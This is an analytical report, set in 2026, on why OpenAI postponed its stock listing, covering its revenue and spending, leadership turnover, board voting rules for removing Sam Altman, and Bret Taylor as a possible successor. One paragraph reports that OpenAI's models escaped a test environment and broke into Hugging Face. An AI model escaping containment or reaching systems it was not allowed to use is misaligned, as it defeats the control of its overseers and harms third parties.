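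Critics of Musk also say that he and other rivals are trying to turn regulators against OpenAI. Comer had supported Musk's work at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, and he wrote to Altman during Musk's trial, citing Brockman's testimony from that week. It is plausible that the trial prompted his letter, but the committee chairman could have acted on news reports without any encouragement from Musk. Nobody has shown that Musk asked for either letter.

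Party loyalty does not explain the letters well, because Altman is also an ally of President Trump and has generally supported Republican efforts to pass industry-friendly AI rules. Republicans were also not alone in asking for closer SEC review. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition made a similar request about OpenAI, and less than a week before the attorneys general wrote, SOC Investment Group had asked the SEC to look carefully at the accounts of Musk's company SpaceX before its listing.

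Control of the House committee will probably change in January 2027. Robert Garcia, the Democrat who received a copy of Comer's letter, is likely to become its chairman, according to CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump*. His letters in November were about the Trump administration and the Trump family's businesses, so OpenAI may not be a priority for him. If he did ask for the audit committee's records, the request would be hard to dismiss as a Republican favour to Musk.

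## Whether OpenAI was ready to list

OpenAI might have been unready to list in 2026 regardless of Altman's investments in startups. A company going public needs accounts that will withstand scrutiny, a believable way to fund its plans, and executives who will stay long enough to explain both to investors. In April, reporters described doubts inside OpenAI about its accounts and plans, and attributed most of them to Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer. Several senior people left or went on leave the same month.

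### Altman's timetable and Friar's doubts

Altman was reportedly pushing to list by the fourth quarter of 2026, despite his "0%" remark, while Friar thought OpenAI would not be ready that year. She also doubted that slowing revenue growth could support about $600 billion of planned spending on computing. Outlook Business, citing The Information, wrote that the tension had led Altman to leave her out of several discussions about infrastructure and capital.

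If that is true, it was a bad way to prepare an S-1, the registration statement for a listing. American law requires the chief financial officer to sign it, and investors can sue the signers over false statements in it. Friar would have been vouching for spending plans she had not helped to make.

She also saw a risk in where OpenAI's money came from. Amazon and Nvidia promised much of the $122 billion round, and both sell OpenAI cloud services or chips. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker gets its cash back, reports a large sale and keeps a stake in OpenAI. It might pay more for the shares than an investor with nothing to sell OpenAI, so the $852 billion valuation may be a poor guide to what the public would pay.

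The Journal published *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO* (2026) on 27 April, eleven days after its report on Altman's investments. The article said Friar had told other leaders she was worried that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough. According to Bloomberg Law's summary, *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals* (2026), the company had missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among business customers. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February, short of the billion OpenAI had wanted by the end of 2025.

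Friar's reported worry about disclosure is the most relevant to the listing. Fortune (2026) separately reported that she was privately concerned that OpenAI did not yet meet the standards of public markets. All of these accounts depend on unnamed people. The Information and the Journal published theirs separately but could have spoken to the same insiders.

### What Altman and Friar denied

Altman and Friar responded jointly to the second Journal article. "This is ridiculous," they told Reuters, and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can", according to The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. OpenAI called the article "prime clickbait" and said its business was doing well (*OpenAI says it is “firing on all cylinders”*, 2026).

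In the quoted part of their joint statement, Altman and Friar didn't deny the missed targets, discuss when OpenAI should list or say whether Altman had kept Friar out of meetings. They could both want OpenAI to buy as much computing power as it "can" and still disagree about how much it can afford.

Friar could also hardly have said anything else, because a chief financial officer confirming doubts about the company's ability to pay would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. The day after the article appeared, Oracle's shares fell about 5%, CoreWeave's 7% and SoftBank's nearly 10% in Tokyo, because all three companies depend heavily on OpenAI's success. Gene Munster, a technology analyst at Deepwater Asset Management, told Fortune that he believed the story but thought people were over-analysing it, since OpenAI was still growing and AI was at an early stage.

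### How fast revenue would have to grow

The disagreement about spending is largely about growth. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had about $13 billion in revenue and $8 billion in losses in 2025. For 2026, it was aiming for $30 billion in revenue and expected to burn $25 billion in cash. The $600 billion for computing through 2030, spread evenly over the five years from 2026, comes to $120 billion a year, four times the 2026 revenue target.

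The table starts from $30 billion in 2026 and applies three constant growth rates.

| Yearly revenue growth after 2026 | Revenue in 2030 | Total revenue, 2026 to 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $152 billion | $396 billion |
| 73% | $269 billion | About $600 billion |
| 100% | $480 billion | $930 billion |

If OpenAI's revenue grew 50% a year, an excellent rate for almost any other company, it could spend all of that revenue on computing and still be about $200 billion short. Revenue would have to grow about 73% a year just to cover the computing bill, with nothing left for salaries. The plan would look affordable if revenue doubled every year.

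Altman had some reason to expect revenue to grow 131% in one year, from $13 billion to $30 billion. The more recent figures supported Friar. OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month in March, so it would have needed to average nearly $2.7 billion a month for the rest of the year to reach its target. It had also recently missed several monthly goals.

Much also depends on whether OpenAI was committed to spending the $600 billion. The Decoder described it as spending that Altman had locked in through deals signed in 2025. Other accounts treat it as a plan. 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI told investors in February it was aiming to spend about that much in total by 2030. A company can cut planned spending when sales disappoint, but it may still have to pay for what it has contracted to buy. The public doesn't know how many of the contracts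 let OpenAI delay, cancel or resell the capacity.

Altman's spending plan needed more capital than private investors might be willing to supply, so he had a reason to list early and raise money by selling shares. But to list, OpenAI would have to publish the accounts and risks that worried Friar.

### Directors question the data-centre deals

For some months before the April article, board members had also been scrutinising the data-centre deals and questioning Altman's push for more capacity while growth slowed, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Data Center Plans in Question After Revenue Miss*. Friar and other executives were trying to control spending, which put them at odds with Altman.

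The directors and Friar had backed the same approach when ChatGPT's growth looked unstoppable, according to *OpenAI Has Missed Key Growth Targets*, a summary of the Journal's reporting. User growth cooled late in 2025, which gave those who had approved contracts on the old forecast good reason to review them, so the change of mind doesn't mean that Altman had misled them.

This scrutiny slightly helps Altman's defenders on the conflict-of-interest question, because it suggests that the board will challenge him even on a plan he cared about a great deal, one 1,200 times as large as the proposed $500 million investment in Helion. But nobody has reported that the directors blocked a data-centre deal. *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column, predicted that directors might nudge Altman on spending but would be reluctant to dismiss him again.

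### Who was running OpenAI

Simo, effectively the company's number two, went on medical leave in the same weeks as these disputes. Brockman, one of four executives who covered for her, took over product strategy, including the "super app" that would combine OpenAI's chatbot, coding tool and web browser. The super app was part of OpenAI's effort to cut back on side projects. The company also put ChatGPT and its coding product Codex together under Brockman.

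On 9 July Simo announced that her recovery would take longer than she had expected and that she would become a part-time adviser rather than return to her job, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*. Her duties went to Brockman, Friar and Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer. OpenAI had no plans to hire a replacement, and CNBC called Brockman the new second-in-command, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026).

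Others left for different reasons. *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026) lists them, drawing on an article in The Verge. In April the head of the video generator Sora, the vice-president for science and the technology chief of business applications left OpenAI, and the marketing chief went on medical leave. In August Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left after eight months. Brad Lightcap, who had been chief operating officer for years before taking charge of "special projects", announced that month that he was leaving to start something new.

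Most of these changes gave Brockman more to run. A reorganisation put him in charge of nearly all of OpenAI's commercial work, and he reported only to Altman. When asked about the turnover on CNBC, he replied, "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant." But in October employees forced him to back down in an internal dispute, as Lovely (2026) reported from Slack messages in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*.

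Parekh thought the changes looked deliberate, because a company preparing to list often removes layers of management and expensive executives. He also found it unusual to see so many changes in such a short time. Simo's illness was not part of a plan. Neither illness nor a wish to start a company is evidence that Altman manages people badly.

The turnover would still have made a listing in late 2026 harder, because investors at the road show want to question the people responsible for sales. Dresser was responsible for sales when OpenAI filed its draft S-1 in June but had left by the end of August. Brockman would have answered investors' questions instead, and he had been running most of the commercial side for only a few months.

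### From the June filing to the September postponement

OpenAI submitted its S-1 confidentially in early June, the third of three large AI companies to file, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). After that, its leaders gave several different dates and reasons.

On 10 June, PYMNTS reported that Altman had told employees to expect a listing "within the next year" (*OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, Dina relayed reports that he was holding out for a higher valuation (*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026). In August, Friar told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026), or sooner if growth held (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027,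 or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). Altman then told Fortune that OpenAI would not list in 2026, the first on-the-record confirmation (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who | When OpenAI would list | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Altman, reportedly | Fourth quarter of 2026 | None reported |
| April | Friar, reportedly | After 2026 | Organisation not ready |
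| 10 June | Altman, to staff | Within the next year | None reported |
| Late June | Altman, reportedly | Perhaps 2027 | Wanted a $1 trillion valuation |
| 19 August | Friar, to staff | 2027, or sooner | Sooner if growth held |
| 11 September | Altman, to Fortune | Not 2026 | Safety and alignment work |

Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, identified three explanations for the 2027 listing date: valuation, readiness and safety. Stan put Friar's staff meeting before the June reports, but it took place in August. In the correct order, the safety explanation came last, about eleven weeks after the press first reported the 2027 date.

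Altman's account was broader than the headlines, since he also told Fortune that OpenAI would list when both the business and society were ready. The first condition is close to what Friar had reportedly been arguing in April. Altman may have had several reasons and mentioned the one that mattered most to him that week, when a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone.

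Friar's position at OpenAI had improved by then. In April Altman had reportedly been leaving her out of meetings. In July she took on some of Simo's duties, and by September she was due to play a leading role in the listing, Estrada reported. The company had also adopted something close to her timetable.

### Private money instead of a listing

Days after Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported early talks with investors that could value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion or more. Investors had approached the company. They proposed a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. Even the lower figure was 41% above the March valuation and higher than the $1 trillion Altman had reportedly wanted from a listing.

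At that point, delaying the listing looked like a clever decision, because investors were offering OpenAI a better price without a prospectus or any new public disclosure of Altman's dealings.

OpenAI lowered both the valuation and the size of its offer to investors. By October it was asking funds in the United Arab Emirates and the asset manager BlackRock for $30 billion at a price it had set itself, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (The News International, 2026) reported that it had wanted a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion but settled for $1.25 trillion, not counting the new money. People close to the deal called it an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). A week later OpenAI cut the amount to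 about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026).

OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by early November and then gave investors more time to commit. One financial adviser spoke of "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

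*OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), drawing on the same article, reported that investors complained they could not see OpenAI's finances clearly and that it was spending cash too fast. OpenAI had told investors in September that its annualised revenue would be about $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than they had understood a month earlier. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, and companies can calculate it in different ways.

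The gap may come from comparing a forecast with current sales. The Financial Times had put annualised revenue at just over $40 billion in August, and $70 billion matches what OpenAI reportedly hoped to reach by the end of the year. But professional investors were confused about a basic number, the sort of problem Friar had reportedly warned about in April. The confusion supports her warning, but it also reflects badly on her department because she was the executive responsible for OpenAI's figures.

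### OpenAI in December 2026

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. But growth had stopped by early October and OpenAI didn't release the model until 17 November, so its reception can explain only the last two weeks of November.

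OpenAI's full-year revenue has probably beaten the April target of $30 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion was 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, so OpenAI's was about $10 billion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports growth of 50% from the second quarter to the third, so second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion. Adding $6 billion for the first quarter and $12.5 billion for the fourth gives roughly $35 billion for the year.

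OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, $20 billion (80%) more than it had forecast early in the year, while its revenue is perhaps $5 billion above plan. It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion, or about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. On these figures, Friar's reported fear about sales was excessive for 2026, but her fear about paying the bills was justified.

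OpenAI is not about to run out of money. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last about three years at the 2027 rate. Amazon's $35 billion from the March round is less certain because it is conditional.

Anthropic has shown that a listing in late 2026 was possible. It also filed confidentially in June, and it went public in November, raising $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. That was less than many had expected, but by 4 December its shares were 45% above the offer price. 虎嗅网 reported that OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027. Brockman had told a conference on 4 November only that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026).

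### Who the delay vindicates

OpenAI did not list on the timetable Altman had wanted, and its spending ran far over forecast while he was chief executive. The shareholders who doubted him in April can fairly criticize his management for both, but these failings do little to support the worry about his private investments. In September, five months after the Journal report and four months after the trial exhibit became public, investors were offering 41% more for OpenAI than in March. They later became reluctant, reportedly because of opaque accounts, cash burn and falling AI shares, and none of the reports mentions Helion.

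Friar judged the timing best. She reportedly said OpenAI would not be ready to list in 2026, and it did not list that year. A fourth-quarter listing would also have gone badly soon afterwards, because OpenAI's first results as a public company would have shown that growth had stalled. Early investors would probably still have been under lock-up.

But Friar could have been right about the date for the wrong reason. By August she was telling staff that OpenAI might list before 2027 if growth held, so she seems to have thought the company's organisation was no longer the main obstacle.

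Reports of a 2027 date came out in June, so Altman's safety reason cannot have been the original cause of the delay, though it could have been sufficient by September. He told Vanity Fair that the mission comes before the share price, and a chief executive who believes that might well dislike facing quarterly results during a safety crisis. The June reports fit that claim less well, since he was supposedly waiting for a higher price.

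Anthropic's listing also casts some doubt on Altman's explanation. Anthropic went public two months after the September alarm, which the resignation of one of its own researchers had helped start. Altman may think Anthropic was wrong to list. But if he wanted to keep OpenAI private to avoid pressure to release models quickly, OpenAI should have become slower or more cautious about releasing them, and it released GPT-6.2 about two months after the interview.

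Documents that OpenAI has not published could distinguish between these explanations. The SEC's comments on the draft S-1 would be the best test of Friar's view. If regulators still had serious questions in September about how OpenAI counted revenue, or if its auditors had found major weaknesses in its financial controls, the company was not ready, whatever Altman thought about safety. The banks' advice to OpenAI in June would show whether Altman had turned down a listing because of the price. Minutes of board meetings between June and September would show whether directors had discussed delaying the listing for safety reasons before Altman mentioned safety in public, and whether they set any conditions for going ahead. A listing in early 2027 would be easier to reconcile with Altman's explanation if OpenAI could say what safety work it had completed since September.

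The doubters would need other evidence, such as an investor who refused to join the autumn round, or demanded a lower price, because of Altman's outside holdings. Investors in that round negotiated privately and could have asked for the audit committee's findings on Helion as a condition of investing.

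## Who could replace Altman, and Bret Taylor as the candidate

By the autumn of 2026 some investors had cut the sums they were offering OpenAI, but its directors, not its investors, decide whether to dismiss its chief executive. The directors sit on two boards with almost the same members.

### How directors could dismiss Altman

The OpenAI Foundation controls the business through its Class N shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as long as the foundation holds those shares, only its board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and the board can also remove them. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, secured the same commitment, according to Delaware News (2025), the state government's news site.

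OpenAI Group's directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Before October 2025, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could fire Altman. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports that dismissing him now requires the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors. The article summarises an analysis by Schizer, Musk's paid expert, so the rule's exact wording may differ materially.

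At the time of the trial, OpenAI Group had six outside directors. Removing Altman would have taken four votes, so three directors could have blocked it. Shopifreaks said he needed only two allies, but that is correct only if his own vote counts, and the rule excludes employees. OpenAI has since added two outside directors, so removing him now takes six of eight votes, and three directors can still block it.

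The rule would not have saved him in 2023. The board had three outside directors then, and all three voted to fire him.

The foundation's board could also get around the two-thirds rule. It has eleven members, so if it decides by simple majority, six of them could remove Altman's defenders from OpenAI Group's board. Two of the eleven, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, have no vote at OpenAI Group but could cast the deciding votes on the foundation's board.

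| Outside directors of OpenAI Group who want Altman out | Can they dismiss him directly? | What they would need from the foundation's board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 of 8 | Yes | Nothing |
| 5 of 8 | No | One more vote, to remove one defender and leave 5 of 7 |
| 4 of 8 | No | Kolter and Christiano, to remove two defenders and leave 4 of 6 |
| 3 of 8 | No | More votes than Kolter and Christiano can supply |

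Directors would probably try hard to avoid removing colleagues to fire the chief executive. It would look like a purge, and OpenAI would have to explain it to investors while preparing a listing.

The agreements with the attorneys general do not require anyone's permission to change the chief executive. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for OpenAI Group or a cut in its own rights, but this requirement does not cover dismissing Altman.

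The attorneys general could still put pressure on the directors. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general can act if the foundation's directors fail to remove people who undermine the mission. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July 2026 that California's attorney general had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, but they did not say whether it covered Altman's conduct.

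### Who sits on the two boards

OpenAI's page about its structure lists eight foundation directors. The company named David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment in September. If nobody has left since, the boards are as follows.

| Director | Background | Foundation board | OpenAI Group board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor | Co-founder of Sierra | Chair | Chair |
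| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Member | Member |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder of Quora | Member | Member |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Member | Member |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Member | Member |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Member | Member |
| Nicole Seligman | Former Sony executive | Member | Member |
| David Vélez | Founder and head of Nubank | Member | Member |
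| Robin Vince | Head of BNY | Member | Member |
| Jeremy "Zico" Kolter | AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon | Member | Observer without a vote |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Member | Observer without a vote |

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors would thus be supervising themselves. At OpenAI Group they must usually weigh stockholders' interests as well as the mission, and both attorneys general required yearly training on how the two sets of duties differ. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, doubted that people could keep the two roles apart when so much money was involved. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she said, as quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

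The attorneys general also required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano's appointment, about a month before the deadline, seems to meet the purpose of that condition. But the California text says "current" director, which most naturally means someone already on the board in October 2025. Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, was not on the board then.

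Vélez and Vince run companies that buy OpenAI's services, and OpenAI profiles both companies on its website, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). A bank that depends on OpenAI's products might want stricter management, so customers aren't necessarily lenient toward a supplier's chief executive. But neither man would welcome the sort of chaos that followed Altman's firing in 2023.

The foundation also has no chief executive of its own and no known staff for overseeing OpenAI Group. If its directors wanted to investigate Altman, they would have to hire outside lawyers, as the board did after his firing, or rely on people who work for him.

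They had a serious reason to question OpenAI's management in July 2026, when the company disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the foundation's safety committee would oversee the investigation, and Altman kept his job. Kolter testified in May that the committee had twice formally asked to delay model releases and had met no resistance. However, asking Altman to delay a release by a few weeks is a much smaller step than asking him to leave.

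### What shareholders can do

Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation that shareholders can remove directors with a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the foundation can remove at most a third of the board, or three of nine directors, in any twelve months. Only the foundation can appoint replacements.

They could vote Altman off the board this way, but he would still be chief executive. To get him out of that job, they would have to remove the directors protecting him and hope the remaining directors dismissed him before the foundation filled the empty seats.

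Even that would need near-unanimous support from shareholders other than the foundation. When OpenAI reorganised, the foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If all those shares carry votes and the foundation opposed the removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. Microsoft could then block it by abstaining, because employees and other investors held less than two-thirds of the total. OpenAI has issued new shares since then, including those in the $122 billion round, but not enough to change this. If the largest investors backed Altman, as the Journal reported, the shareholders who had doubts in April 2026 were far short of the required majority.

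Investors have more influence through their money than through their votes. OpenAI was still trying to complete a funding round in November, and a fund considering a large investment could ask for a succession plan, or for an independent review of Altman's investments, before signing. A small fund that already owns shares has much less bargaining power. It can refuse to buy more, but that gives it no more influence than the thousands of other funds from which OpenAI never expected investment.

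A fall in OpenAI's share price would directly hurt the foundation, whose stake Not For Private Gain put at close to $200 billion in September. If worries about Altman lowered the listing price by 10%, the foundation would lose nearly $20 billion on paper, about twenty times the minimum it planned to give away in the year from March 2026. Directors who care only about the mission would then have a reason to listen to investors. But they might equally decide that the drop would be temporary and that losing Altman would do more harm.

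The shareholders who doubted Altman applied pressure by talking to the Journal. This led Taylor, the chairman, to state a position and gave Congress and ten attorneys general something to cite. But that position was a public endorsement of Altman, which made it more awkward for Taylor to change his mind later.

OpenAI's listing might increase or reduce investors' power. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's Class N rights will survive the listing. If the foundation gave them up, ordinary shareholders might be able to elect directors, as they do at most listed companies. The California agreement lets the foundation's board decide whether to keep the rights.

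OpenAI considered giving its nonprofit special voting rights in February 2025, while it was fighting off Musk's takeover offer. Fortune (2025) wrote that such powers could help the board resist hostile bids and overrule other investors. Those investors would include a shareholder with a reasonable complaint about Helion.

Altman is less protected from removal than the heads of some competitors. Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company listed, Stokel-Walker reported, although an independent trust can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. Altman has no block of shares to vote, so he keeps his job only as long as enough directors support him.

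### Why 2023 is a poor guide to the votes

Investors had less formal power in 2023 than they do now. They had a claim on OpenAI's profits but no seat on its board, and Altman's firing surprised them, according to Fortune (2023). He still returned after a revolt by more than 90% of the staff, according to LegalTech News (2024).

According to Wang, Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, said that Nadella had been "instrumental" in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. Nadella said he was trying to stabilise OpenAI. On either account, the directors had full legal authority but gave way to people who had no legal authority over them.

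In May 2025, once it was clear that the nonprofit would keep control, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted that the events of 2023 could "in theory" happen again. But the outside pressure in 2023 all favoured Altman. Shareholders who want him out would need the staff to accept a new leader and the biggest investors to change sides. The directors would probably agree to act without a contested vote if both happened. If neither did, a dismissal might not last even with six votes out of eight.

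### Taylor's record

The shareholders who doubted Altman wanted Bret Taylor to replace him. Taylor is an engineer who became an executive, and he has spent most of his career at companies that were public or about to go public.

| Period | Role |
| --- | --- |
| 2005 | Co-created Google Maps |
| Until 2012 | Chief technology officer of Facebook |
| November 2021 to January 2023 | Co-chief executive of Salesforce |
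| November 2021 to October 2022 | Chairman of Twitter |
| 2023 onwards | Co-founder and head of Sierra |
| November 2023 onwards | Chairman of OpenAI |

Taylor was head of engineering at Facebook when it listed in May 2012, so he has seen a very large technology listing from the inside, but he was not the person answering investors' questions. As co-chief executive of Salesforce, he did have to face shareholders every quarter, though only for fourteen months and alongside Marc Benioff, the company's founder. He has never been the sole chief executive of a listed company, but neither has Altman, so Taylor still has the advantage in experience.

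The best evidence of how Taylor behaves under pressure comes from Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk agreed in 2022 to buy the company for $44 billion, then tried to back out, and Twitter sued him. *Bret Taylor faced off against Elon Musk in the Twitter takeover drama* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Taylor, rather than the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, dealt with Musk during the court fight. Musk posted constantly, while Taylor said little in public and maintained that Twitter would win. Musk eventually paid the original price.

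Shareholders did very well out of this, but Musk fired Agrawal and withheld a $38.7 million exit payment from him. The episode suggests that Taylor is patient, hard to provoke and willing to enforce a contract against a very rich opponent, which is useful in someone who has to judge Altman's deals. But selling a company differs from running one that expects to burn $40 billion in a year. Taylor would have to persuade investors to keep funding that, and his record offers much less evidence about whether he could.

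Taylor is not an AI researcher. That would matter at OpenAI, whose value depends on its next model, because the chief executive decides how to divide scarce computing power between research and products. Stokel-Walker notes that under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the chief executive or a designee also makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The foundation's safety committee can overrule a decision to release.

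Altman isn't a researcher either, so this objection is weaker than it first appears. But he has run a research laboratory for seven years and has had time to learn which of its scientists to believe, while Taylor has been only a part-time chairman, for three years. Scientists who distrust a manager from the software business could easily find work at a competitor.

Taylor's view of the foundation may also trouble people who care most about the mission. When asked at the Musk trial about the nonprofit's safety staff, he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the public benefit corporation "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objected that this ignored the foundation's duty to oversee the company. He may only have meant that the foundation employs no safety researchers, which is true, but he chairs the board that is supposed to hold Altman to the mission.

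### Sierra and Taylor's own conflict of interest

If Taylor replaced Altman, OpenAI would still have a chief executive with a fortune in another company. Taylor started Sierra with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive. Sierra sells AI agents that answer customers' questions for businesses, and investors valued it at $10 billion in September 2025. Its agents have run on OpenAI's models and those of OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI also sells agents to businesses, so it can be both Sierra's supplier and its rival.

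Suppose Taylor owns a quarter of Sierra, a figure chosen only for illustration. His stake would have been worth $2.5 billion at the 2025 valuation, compared with $1.7 billion for Altman's Helion stake at the end of that year. If OpenAI charged Sierra $20 million less than it charged similar customers, Taylor's share of the savings would be about $5 million. He could also gain without a discount by learning which features OpenAI planned to launch and steering Sierra away from them.

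Taylor already has some of this conflict as chairman. OpenAI counts him as an independent director, which its agreement with California defines as someone with no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. OpenAI Group's board, which Taylor chairs, decides who meets that standard. Outsiders can't check which discussions he has to leave or whether anyone compares the prices Sierra pays with what other customers pay.

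Taylor runs and partly owns Sierra, so OpenAI would very probably have to report any sizeable business with it in a public S-1. Readers could then compare his dealings with Altman's.

Taylor's conflict is simpler than Altman's in that directors have to watch one known company instead of 400 or more. If Taylor became chief executive, he would presumably have to stop running Sierra, and he could sell his shares or put them beyond his control. He might find buyers more easily than Altman would for his Helion stake. Unless Taylor sold, though, a shareholder who objected to Altman's outside interests would still have a chief executive with a large outside stake. He would not have Altman's many small ones, but his company is much closer to OpenAI's own business.

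### Can he judge Altman fairly?

Being named as the successor puts Taylor in an awkward position as chairman. If he wants the job, he gains from finding fault with Altman. If he doesn't, he may be too lenient, because a harsh finding could leave him with the job or make him look ambitious. His history with Altman also gives him a reason to be lenient. He joined the board when Altman returned and has vouched for him ever since, so concluding that Altman had misled directors would mean admitting that he himself had been wrong for some time.

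None of this shows that Taylor has been unfair. A chairman with no ambitions and no history with the chief executive would be easier to trust but would know less.

Recusal is the obvious remedy, but it could make Altman harder to dismiss. If Taylor stepped out of a vote on Altman and the rule still counted him among the eight outside directors, six of the other seven would have to vote for dismissal. Altman would then need only two defenders instead of three. If the rule left Taylor out of the count, five of the seven votes would be enough. A careful board would settle which count applies before any such vote.

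Directors could also take the assessment away from Taylor. The California agreement requires OpenAI Group to have a nominating and governance committee made up only of independent directors. That committee would be well suited to comparing candidates, but using it would help only if Taylor weren't a member. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation of who sits on the committee, or even that it exists. Its members could hire a law firm to examine Altman's conduct and a recruiter to look for candidates outside the company, so that Taylor would compete for the job like any other candidate.

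### Taylor's interest in the job, and the alternatives

Taylor gave no sign of wanting to be chief executive in the remarks Jin and Clark quoted, but he was unlikely to do so while endorsing Altman. His other commitments are better evidence that he doesn't want the job, since he would have to hand over a company he founded only three years ago.

Taylor was the only successor the Journal reported any shareholders favouring. Brockman would be the most obvious choice in an emergency because he already runs most of the commercial side. But he would be a poor choice for Altman's doubters because he has financial ties to Altman and to some of the same startups.

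Friar knows the accounts better than anyone, but investors' confusion about revenue in the autumn would make her a harder choice to defend. Vélez and Vince have experience running listed companies, which Taylor partly lacks, but each would have to leave a large bank to take the job.

If OpenAI still plans to list in the first half of 2027, the directors have limited time to decide on a replacement. If the company replaced Altman after publishing its prospectus, it would have to revise the document and explain his departure to investors a few weeks before asking them to buy shares.

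## What happened when other companies changed their leader before listing

The office-rental company WeWork published its prospectus in 2019, replaced its founder as chief executive six weeks later, and withdrew its listing within another week. Uber replaced its founder in 2017 and listed in 2019. Neither case shows whether changing leaders helps, because nobody knows how either company would have done under its founder. Economists have studied thousands of less famous startups, but their findings depend on how they account for the fact that companies rarely replace founders at random.

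### Struggling companies replace more founders

Investors often replace a founder because the business is in trouble. A simple comparison then blames the new leader for problems that came first.

Suppose 100 startups are healthy and 100 are struggling. If their founders stayed, half of the healthy ones and a tenth of the struggling ones would go on to a listing or a good sale. A new leader would raise any startup's chance by ten percentage points. Investors replace the founders of 10 healthy startups and 40 struggling ones. On average, 14 of those 50 succeed, or 28%, compared with 51 of the 150 that keep their founders, or 34%. The startups with new leaders do worse by six points, even though the change improved each one's chances, because most of them were already struggling.

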